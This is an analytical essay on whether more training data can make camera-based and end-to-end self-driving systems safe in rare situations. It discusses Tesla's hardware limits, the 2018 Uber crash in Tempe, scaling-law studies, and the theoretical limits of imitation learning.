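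In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Waymo would expect cameras to fail in these conditions, but opening an investigation is not a finding of a defect. It is also impossible to calculate a crash rate from four crashes alone, or to tell from them how a car with lidar and radar would have done in the same places. The cause could equally have been the software's failure to slow the car down, rather than a limit of the cameras.

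Tesla replies that people drive by sight. This shows that light carries enough information to drive as well as people do, but it is weaker evidence about Tesla's cars. A camera may capture less than an eye in difficult light, and a driver can lower a visor or lean to see past an obstruction, though a Tesla can look in every direction at once. People also crash in fog and glare, so their example doesn't show that sight is enough to meet the much higher standard Dolgov wants.

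Tesla has accepted that some of its cars' cameras are inadequate. Quartz (2026) reports Musk saying that about 4 million older Teslas would need new cameras and computers before they could drive unsupervised.

The robotaxi service is better evidence for Tesla's side. In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk says he knows of "zero injuries" in more than 10 million autonomous miles, which is Tesla's own figure. There are doubts about how many of those miles were driverless, but cars without lidar do now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so cameras are evidently enough for some operational design domain. But the service runs in Texas and Florida, so it provides little evidence about driving in snow. Americans also drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 10 million miles are too few to show that camera-only cars match people on deaths,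 let alone that they do much better.

### The limit set by the car's computer

The car's computer limits which models a self-driving system can use, because the network must be small and fast enough to run in the car. Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), is the clearest example. Tesla sold cars with it from 2019 onwards and told buyers that they had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving", according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and named memory bandwidth as one of the main reasons, according to Quartz.

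Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that a chip can move between its memory and its processors. If a network's parameters don't fit in the small memory on the chip itself, the computer has to read them in again for each new decision. A rough upper limit on the network's size is then

largest number of parameters = bandwidth ÷ (decisions per second × bytes per parameter)

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that HW3 has only about an eighth of the effective bandwidth of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had planned for a third. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that he blamed a fault in the chip's network controller, which came from another company. Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes per second for an HW3 chip and 224 for AI4. An eighth of 224 is 28, so HW3's effective bandwidth would be about 40% of its published figure.

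The table applies the formula to one chip, assuming one byte per parameter. Tesla's cameras record 36 frames a second, so 36 decisions a second would be one per frame.

| Computer | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Parameters at 36 decisions a second | Parameters at 10 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3, published | 68 | 1.9 billion | 6.8 billion |
| HW3, from Musk's remark | 28 | 0.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
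| AI4 | 224 | 6.2 billion | 22.4 billion |

The real limits are lower, because images and intermediate results also use bandwidth. A designer can fit a larger network by having it decide less often, but the car then travels farther between decisions. At 45 miles an hour, it travels about 56 centimetres between decisions if the network makes 36 a second, and 2 metres if it makes ten. Engineers can also run different parts of a network at different rates, as Waymo does with its fast and slow components.

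More driving data doesn't change any number in the table. HW3 cars are part of the fleet that has supplied Tesla with so many recordings, yet they run a reduced version of the software, v14 Lite, and version 15 runs only on AI4. Tesla, the most prominent advocate for data, has therefore accepted that more data won't remove a limit in millions of its own cars.

More data can still improve a network that fits within the car's computing limit. Waymo says its small onboard models improve faster with scale because they learn from its larger ones. A large model trained on more driving can improve a small one until the small one has no capacity left to represent better behaviour.

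Nobody has published how small a network can be and still drive safely without supervision. *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Musk thought in 2019 that HW3 was powerful enough, and that Tesla later attributed HW3's shortcomings to driving needing more computing power than expected. The new explanation may also matter in court, since a hardware defect is legally different from a mistaken estimate. AI4 has several times HW3's bandwidth, but private cars with AI4 still need a supervising driver. Electrek notes that Tesla has followed AI4 with a revised version and announced another for 2027, while maintaining that the original AI4 is good enough. Either AI4 also has too little computing power or its networks still need more training, and outsiders can't tell which without results for networks of different sizes.

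### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A car can have good sensors and enough computing power and still fail because of how its parts work together. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car equipped with cameras, lidar and radar struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the failure of the safety operator, who was looking at a phone, to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Its report describes in detail what the software did.

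Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car was then about 100 metres away and, with firm braking, could have stopped in about 40 metres. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification from lidar | Predicted movement |
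|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. If an object moves sideways at 1.3 metres a second, two positions recorded a second apart are enough to calculate its speed and predict that it will move another 5.2 metres in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The software couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object.

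The system also predicted movement by assigning each object a goal suited to its type. A vehicle might be given the goal of continuing along its lane, and a pedestrian near a crosswalk might be given the goal of crossing. But the system was not designed to assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, such as Herzberg.

The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit her at about 39 miles an hour.

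More recordings of people pushing bicycles at night might have trained the classifier to recognise Herzberg early and consistently. According to the NTSB, the software could predict a pedestrian's path from measured speed even away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. A better classifier might therefore have saved her without any change to the rest of the system.

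Data could have prevented this crash, but the next unfamiliar object, perhaps someone pushing a wheelchair loaded with boxes, could have set off the same sequence. With more training, the classifier would reclassify objects less often, but the software would still lose an object's history whenever that happened, and it would still wait a second before braking. Keeping the history would help with every object that the software classified inconsistently, including types that nobody had recorded. In this sense, the limit was in the system's structure.

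Tesla could cite the lost history as a severe example of Elluswamy's complaint that hand-made interfaces discard information, and argue that a network trained end to end could have learned to keep it. Waymo could respond that the car lacked an independent check, because Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

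Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. When the company ran the newer version on the sensor recordings from the crash, it began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version also classified Herzberg correctly, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the redesign and how much from a better classifier.

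## Whether errors in rare situations keep falling as data grows

Scaling studies isolate the effect of more training better than Uber's test did. Researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger datasets, measure the error each time and fit a curve to the results. As in Mobileye's theory, the curve is usually a power law, and a smaller exponent means slower improvement.

Tesla and Wayve need the error to keep falling in rare and dangerous situations, where Mobileye's theory predicts very slow progress. Most published curves describe average driving, so they are only indirect evidence about this disagreement.

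### Waymo's 447,000 hours

The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks received the positions of road users, road lines and traffic lights, with five seconds of history, rather than camera images. They predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Another system had already done the perception, so the study measures only prediction and planning.

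For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers looked for the best balance between a larger network and more data. If C is the amount of computing used in training, they found

best number of parameters ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing budget, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that collects more data but keeps the same network will therefore gain less than it could. For the same computing budget, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Its smaller size would make the car's computer less of a constraint, at least for planning.

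The loss fell roughly as a power law of compute, but the points curved in a way that a power law plus a constant fitted much better. The constant could be error that no amount of data can remove, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified inputs.

Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the networks to plan a path for Waymo's car and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The number of failed scenarios fell as training computing grew, which is the best published evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But a scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a car that waited safely for much longer than the human could also fail. The study gives no separate curve for collisions, so some of the improvement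 may be closer imitation of human drivers rather than greater safety. The researchers also caution that their computing budgets, which span a little over a factor of 100, cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

DriveGPT, a similar model from Huang and colleagues, also improved with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues report that its larger versions drove well in closed-loop examples, but examples can't show how quickly failures become rarer. Huang's team also had too little computing power to explore the best balance of network size and data over a wide range.

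Another of Waymo's results suggests that large fleets have an advantage. Networks that learned only from other road users' movements could also predict the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A fleet might therefore learn from rare events that happen to the cars around it, which outnumber those that happen to its own cars. However, all the observed road users were near a Waymo car, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

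### NVIDIA's results for each manoeuvre

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues, mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, studied networks that turn camera images directly into a path. They used ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, with driving from more than ten countries. They mainly measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds.

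| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error after 4,096 hours | Error after 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m |
| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m |

The last doubling of the data reduced the errors by only 2.5% to 3.5%. Over the whole range of data sizes, lane keeping improved fastest and lane changing more slowly, while turning improved steadily before starting to level off at the end. None of these manoeuvres is a corner case, but the average error stays close to the figure for lane keeping, and a rare emergency would affect it far less than turning does.

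A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, shifted the whole curve. It needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the accuracy the smaller network reached with 8,192 hours, and about 1,800 hours to do so for lane changes. This agrees with Waymo's finding that the network and the data should grow together.

Adding cameras facing left and right made almost no difference to the average error. In a comparison using 512 hours of data, the extra cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5% but left lane keeping unchanged, so the benefit was hard to see in the average. Naumann and colleagues call these views "essential" for the harder manoeuvres, which is a strong word for a modest gain.

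### Extending the curve

Naumann and colleagues scaled the error so that its highest value was 1 and fitted this formula for the smaller network:

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581. The first term doesn't shrink, so reducing the total by 5% means shrinking the second term from 0.038 to 0.009, which takes a great deal of data. The first three rows of the table use the researchers' estimates, and the other two follow from the formula.

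| Further reduction in error | Total hours needed | Multiple of the largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 37,000 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 281,000 | 34 |
| 6% | 3.6 million | about 450 |
| 7% | Impossible | – |

The 5% reduction would bring the predicted position less than five centimetres closer to the real one, and the estimate of the data needed to achieve it lies 34 times beyond the measured range. The researchers tested their method on a much shorter extrapolation. A curve fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would give an accuracy that actually took 8,192. Extrapolating by a factor of four was already too optimistic, so the figures in the lower rows could be far too low.

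They could also be too pessimistic for a real company, which would enlarge the network as well as add data. Tesla says its fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years a day, which means it drives 3.6 million hours in less than a day. If the formula held that far, such a small network would reach its capacity long before Tesla ran out of recordings.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter network that generates driving video. The researchers predicted its loss to within 3.6% using networks no more than an eighth of its size. But they extrapolated from smaller networks rather than from smaller amounts of data, and a low loss on generated video doesn't show that a car would drive safely.

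### Why the closed-loop results differ

More training data improved NVIDIA's networks much less when they drove a simulated car. Naumann and colleagues tested them on two highway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car went before leaving the drivable area. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither altering the training images nor enlarging the part of the network that plans the path helped.

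Zheng, Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). Their team, which included engineers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, collected 4 million short demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. In open-loop tests, the average distance between predicted and recorded paths fell as a power law as data grew, with an exponent of 0.188. They found no power law in closed-loop tests, where scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, but those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The closed-loop test had only 100 scenes, and Zheng and colleagues note that they had not fully matched its conditions to those of the open-loop test.

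Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found a mismatch because they compared networks of different designs. That can't explain these two results, because both teams kept the design fixed while they added data. Differences in the tests are a more likely explanation. NVIDIA's network learned from real images and then had to drive on simulated ones, while Waymo's received the same kind of object data in training and testing. NVIDIA's network also saw only the current moment and proposed one path. Waymo's had five seconds of history and proposed 128 paths, from which the test program chose.

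The two companies also measured failure differently. Waymo's failures include cases where the car's progress differs too much from the human driver's. Open-loop error also measures distance from the human driver, so the two measures partly agree by definition. NVIDIA counted only departures from the road. Naumann and colleagues partly blame their plateau on the car drifting into positions that the recordings don't contain.

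Both results are weak evidence about today's robotaxis. A car that leaves an almost empty highway after a kilometre is far from ready to carry passengers, so its plateau may reflect a very simple network. Waymo's networks probably drove much better, but its study doesn't show how often they crashed.

### How rare the situations in Waymo's long-tail dataset are

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of rare driving situations that Waymo released for researchers to study directly. It has 4,021 segments of about 20 seconds each, with scenes such as construction zones, animals and debris on the road, cyclists losing control and cars cutting in. Waymo says such situations occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%.

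The 0.03% figure comes from a search through 6.4 million miles of driving. Software picked out 6,888 miles that met the criteria, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. That leaves roughly 2,100 miles, or one in every 3,100, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive about four such miles annually. The figure covers all the categories together, so each kind of situation is rarer. Still, an experienced driver has met most of them. Good results on them would be encouraging, but would give little evidence of how the car handles events that happen once in 100 million miles.

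### Whether a smaller displacement means safer driving

Most scaling studies measure displacement, the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. Displacement is a reasonable measure of how well a network imitates people in ordinary driving, but it can be badly misleading in rare situations because it ignores direction. If a cyclist swerves on the left, a path one metre to the right of the recorded one may be safe, while a path one metre to the left may hit the cyclist.

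Waymo's dataset therefore includes another measure. Human raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. If a network's path closely follows one of these, it receives that path's score. If it strays further away, its score falls, to a minimum of 4. Across 19 networks submitted by outside teams, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between this score and displacement. One network had among the smallest displacements but scored much lower than most, while another scored high despite a larger displacement than many.

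In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assessed safety more directly in 151 scenes from the dataset. Annotators judged whether each proposed path added a danger compared with the expert driver's path.

| Planner | Average displacement over 5 seconds | Paths that added a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

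The planner with the smallest displacement added dangers most often. These percentages are far higher than any crash rate would be, because the annotators also counted possible future risks and poor driving. Even among the paths that raters scored highest, 40% added a danger. In one scene, the expert yielded to a cyclist, but a planner that didn't yield received a perfect 10.

Three of the study's five annotators were researchers on the project, and the other two agreed less consistently. One of the three planners was also the team's own. Three planners are too few to establish that smaller displacement generally goes with more danger, but the results do show that ranking planners by displacement can put them in the wrong order for safety.

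The comparison within each planner matters more for scaling studies. Sun and colleagues found that scenes where a given planner had larger displacements were more likely to involve an added danger, especially when they measured displacement over five seconds rather than three. Falling displacement probably means fewer dangers if a network trained on ten times the data behaves like the same planner with smaller errors. But if the extra data changes which mistakes the network makes, displacement could keep falling while some dangers remain. Nobody has yet applied this test to one design trained on several amounts of data.

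### Collisions in difficult scenes

Few scaling studies report rare situations separately. Baniodeh and colleagues break down their loss by type of road user, and Naumann and colleagues break down their error by manoeuvre, but neither gives a curve for rare events. Waymo chose interesting and varied scenarios for its closed-loop tests, so these were probably harder than average driving. Zheng and colleagues report some uncommon scenario types separately, but only in open-loop tests.

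Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, come closest to measuring how errors in dangerous situations change as data grows. They trained driving models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames and tested all of them on the same 100 challenging scenarios. They also compared two training objectives. The usual one trains the network only to reproduce the driver's path, which gives it a few numbers to learn from in each scene. The other, called world modelling, also trains it to predict camera images. This gives it far more to learn from, because predicting an image requires predicting how other road users will move.

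The table shows how much the errors fell when the data grew a hundredfold, from 700,000 to 70 million frames. The researchers built the two networks from the vision-language models Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

| Starting model | Training objective | Fall in displacement | Fall in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | Path only | 4% | 14% |
| Emu3 | Path and images | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Path only | 22% | 22% |
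| Qwen2.5-VL | Path and images | 21% | 41% |

Collisions kept falling in every case, but slowly. The previous tenfold increase in data had reduced them by 38% to 51%, more than the next hundredfold increase did for most of the networks. The figures in the last column correspond to exponents between about 0.03 and 0.12. This fits the slow progress Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect for rare cases. But Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent in the same range, 0.095, for language models, so such slow progress is not unique to rare driving situations. Two dataset sizes and 100 scenarios are too few to establish a law, and the collision test checks each path against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car.

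World modelling helped, but less uniformly than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that it "amplifies the data scaling law", and for the Emu3 network it does. Without it, the hundredfold increase in data barely changed that network's displacement. But the Qwen network kept improving when trained on paths alone, and at 70 million frames world modelling reduced its displacement by only a further 4%. World modelling also reduced its collisions by 16%, which matters more, but at 700,000 frames the network had 11% more collisions with world modelling than without it.

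In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on a large set of ordinary driving before training them on a smaller set of difficult manoeuvres. Some networks that learned only from paths did worse on the difficult manoeuvres than if they had skipped the ordinary driving, apparently because the patterns they had learned from it were too fixed. The networks that also predicted images did better with the extra data. Neither result shows that the failures are permanent, but a company that changed only the amount of data would have misjudged what networks could learn from its recordings.

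### Noticing the other car too late

Collision rates don't show what a network failed to learn. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the internal values of networks trained on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from those values where a nearby vehicle will be a few seconds later.

More data helped the imitation network ignore distant vehicles and reduced its spurious dependence on traffic. The car left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier. This effect was smaller in networks trained on more data, as Elluswamy would expect.

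Before collisions, however, the probes' signal for the vehicle that the car was about to hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid it. Jeon and colleagues compared these episodes with average driving rather than with close calls in which the car avoided a crash. We would expect late detection in cases where the car crashed, so the comparison doesn't show how often a network trained on more data would detect the other vehicle in time. In another experiment, they changed the network's internal prediction of another vehicle's position, and the network's plan for its own car changed in 36 of 59 cases. Better predictions would therefore probably prevent some crashes.

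The imitation network's closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A network trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions. It learned much more from each recording because it practised in a simulator. The two networks also differed in their inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### A few thousand chosen examples

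Zheng and colleagues tested whether a better mix of data could reduce errors that more data could not. They added examples of two uncommon scenario types in which their network did badly, while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million demonstrations. For lane changes involving a side road, raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the displacement error by 33%. For joining a main road or highway from a side road, raising the number from 643 to 2,569 reduced it by 23%.

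Under the paper's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.188, adding about 17,000 ordinary demonstrations to 2 million would reduce the average error by only 0.2%. A 33% reduction would take nearly 15 million added demonstrations, making the dataset about eight times as large. If errors in lane changes follow the same law as the average, each chosen example reduced them as much as hundreds of ordinary ones would have.

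This supports Mobileye's advice to concentrate training on failures, whether or not its exponents are right. But the researchers already knew which two scenario types to add and had thousands of recordings of them. Both types are ordinary manoeuvres, not emergencies. The study reports only open-loop errors for them and does not report whether performance on other types got worse.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested the effect of targeted data in closed-loop simulation. To use ordinary dashcam videos of rare events, which usually show only the view ahead, they built a network that generates the missing side and rear views. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 driving model in simulated work zones, complex junctions and encounters with cyclists and unusual vehicles. Without further training, the model collided in 59% of the tests. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories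 cut this to 11%, and adding examples of rare events cut it to zero. Generated side and rear views worked about as well as real ones.

The percentages imply only about 18 test scenes, so there were two collisions without the targeted data and none with it. When Liu and colleagues added more rare examples from Waymo's dataset, there was one collision. These numbers are too small to show that the rare examples helped. The random examples clearly helped, perhaps because they taught the model about the simulator or the cameras rather than about rare events.

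### Scenario types left out of training

If a network can handle only the kinds of events it was trained on, it needs examples of every kind, however well a company chooses its data. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a network has this limit by leaving two of their 23 scenario types out of training. In one, the car steers around an obstacle on a highway, and in the other it waits at a junction before turning.

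With 50,000 demonstrations, the network did clearly worse on these types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap disappeared, and its error around highway obstacles was lower than its error on some types it had trained on. The researchers' explanation is that it had learned to drive fast on highways and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and could combine the two.

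This result is what Kendall and Elluswamy hope for, and it counts against the strictest version of Chollet's claim that a network needs examples close to every situation. But the test was easy, because the network had practised both parts of each combination and only had to match a recorded path. A fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic may not break down into parts the network has practised, and the test didn't show whether the network would have stopped in time.

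## Failures that more recordings of human driving cannot remove

Zheng and colleagues scored their network from positions that human drivers had reached, but a car on the road has to continue from wherever its own decisions have taken it. This mismatch is the oldest known problem with imitation learning. Researchers have since found other reasons why a network can predict human driving very well and still drive badly. Unlimited recordings of the usual kind would fix some of these failures but not others.

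### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each wrong decision costs 1, and the imitator makes a wrong one with probability ε in the situations that human drivers reach. Until its first mistake, the car stays in such situations. After it, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case every remaining decision is wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so

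expected extra cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If the mistakes cluster at the start of the drive, the cost can be up to twice as high, so the general bound is T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to examples in which the cost grows this fast.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of wrong decisions would be 0.006 if each mistake affected only one step. The quadratic bound is 3.6 wrong decisions, which would be useless as a bound on the probability of a crash because it exceeds 1. The chance of making any mistake in that minute is still at most 0.6%, but the first mistake can lead to more. A car that strayed in 0.6% of minutes would do so about once every three hours, which would be intolerable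 if it couldn't recover but might hardly matter if it drifted back into its lane.

Ross and colleagues measure recovery by u, the most loss that one wrong decision can add if an expert drives from then on. The bound becomes uTε, so with u = 5 the expected loss in the example is at most 0.03. But ε is now the error rate in situations that the car's own driving leads to, and ordinary recordings don't measure that rate.

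DAgger collects examples in the situations a network reaches when it drives itself. The developer trains a network on human driving, lets it drive, and asks an expert what they would have done at each point it reached. The developer then adds those answers to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats the process. This is still imitation, but the network's own driving now determines which situations the examples cover. A larger archive of people driving well would contain few of those situations.

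### When the quadratic growth disappears

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that more data can remove this growth under certain conditions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result.

Suppose the imitator must be one of M possible functions, one of which is the human driver's, and training rejects any function that ever disagrees with a recording. Take a function that would depart from the human somewhere in a minute of driving with probability q. It survives n recorded minutes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). The chance that any function this bad survives is at most M × e^(−qn), which is no more than δ once

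q ≥ ln(M/δ) / n

With a million functions, 10,000 recorded minutes and δ = 1%, training almost certainly rejects every function that differs from the human driver in more than 0.18% of minutes. The number of decisions per minute doesn't appear in the formula. Although a longer drive gives an imitator more chances to go wrong, a recording of that drive also gives training more chances to reject that imitator. Ross and Bagnell treated ε as fixed, but here it falls as the recordings get longer.

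The full theorem also covers drivers who vary their choices, provided that training uses the log loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to what the driver did. Two other conditions are harder to meet. The total penalty for a drive must not grow with its length, which is reasonable if a crash counts once. The network must also be able to match the human exactly from its inputs.

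*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitators that had less information than their expert and found that their errors grew strongly with the length of the task. Foster's team had found little growth in similar tasks where the imitator could match the expert. Compounding errors may therefore come more from a mismatch between imitator and expert than from a shortage of examples. A small onboard network may be unable to avoid some driving mistakes, and recordings of human driving don't show which of those mistakes would be least harmful.

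### Steering angles and imperfect drivers

Steering angles are continuous, so an imitator may choose 2.001 degrees where a human chose 2. The argument above would reject every function because of such mismatches. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances would normally die out. If an error grew by 1% a step, one centimetre would become 3.9 metres after 600 steps.

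The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. There are too few recordings to tell which system the imitator is controlling, and each expert's way of steadying its own system would destabilise the other. An imitator that follows the recordings closely therefore risks amplifying its own errors. In a simulated example, even random control eventually did better than the learned imitators, because the system was stable if left alone.

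More recordings still reduce the initial error, so this is a shortage of data by the strict definition, though it may be impossible to fix in practice. The theorem covers only imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some fixed random noise. Committing to several actions at a time helped in the simulations, as did diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. The theorem also doesn't apply when the data is spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies, committing to several actions and deliberately recording a wider range of states.

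The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds. That makes it less alarming for cars, because carmakers know very well how a car responds to steering, though they know much less about how other drivers will respond to the car.

Sriraman and colleagues examined a different weakness, mistakes by the expert. Suppose the expert acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each of T steps and otherwise acts at random. In the worst case, the number of recordings an imitator needs to match the expert's correct behaviour grows as 1/(1 − η)^T. Over 600 steps, a 1% error rate multiplies the requirement by about 400, and a 5% rate by about 23 trillion. If the imitator can instead ask the same fallible expert what to do in situations the imitator itself reaches, the requirement grows only with the square of T.

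This theory was written with language models in mind, and its worst case is too pessimistic for most driving. That worst case applies when one mistake can make the rest of a recording useless as an example of correct behaviour. A driver who brakes a little late usually returns to normal driving within seconds, so the rest of the recording is still informative.

### Braking because the brake light is on

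A network trained to imitate human drivers can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When driving the car itself, it would not brake until the light came on, but the light would not come on until it braked. A network that received only images of the road would have to learn to brake in response to what is ahead, such as a pedestrian.

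The driver's previous action can play the same role as the light. If a driver presses the brake once and releases it once in a minute, the rule "do what the driver did a tenth of a second ago" is right at 598 of 600 steps. But a car that drives itself by this rule just repeats its own last action, so it never moves if it starts out stopped and never brakes if it is already moving.

In several simulated control tasks and video games, de Haan and colleagues let the imitator see the previous action as well. These imitators needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without that information, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions.

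| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better and drove worse. An open-loop test would have chosen the wrong one.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) tested whether more demonstrations would help by training networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator. Most of the best results came from 10 hours. As the data grew, more drives failed because the car stopped and never restarted, which they called the inertia problem. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces about 300 frames at ten frames a second, and in nearly all of them the right prediction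 is "stay stopped". Doubling the recordings doubles the number of moments when the car moves off, but they remain just as small a share of the total.

Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, as well as the car's controls, made it rely less on the measured speed. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, where some cars still failed to start moving.

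### What later work changed

The 2019 experiments are no longer good evidence about how much data helps. Codevilla's training town had only 2.9 kilometres of road. At an average of 20 kilometres an hour, 100 hours of driving would cover that distance about 700 times, so the extra hours added little variety. Success rates also varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. In 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues gave Waymo's networks five seconds of history, and the networks still failed less often in closed-loop tests as training grew, so history does not have to make an imitator worse.

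Networks that imitate human drivers can still learn to rely on a misleading input, a problem called causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy for networks that repeat the previous action. It requires no new driving, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a study of robot control, observes that each known form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or expensive questions to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

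*Lao Siji*, a project from November 2026, adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot. Longer training on recorded driving gave the smallest displacement among related versions but added the most at-fault failures in closed-loop simulation. Leaving out a block of extra imitation examples raised the driving score slightly, by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results show that a model can get better at imitating human driving without driving better, but they don't identify causal confusion as the reason.

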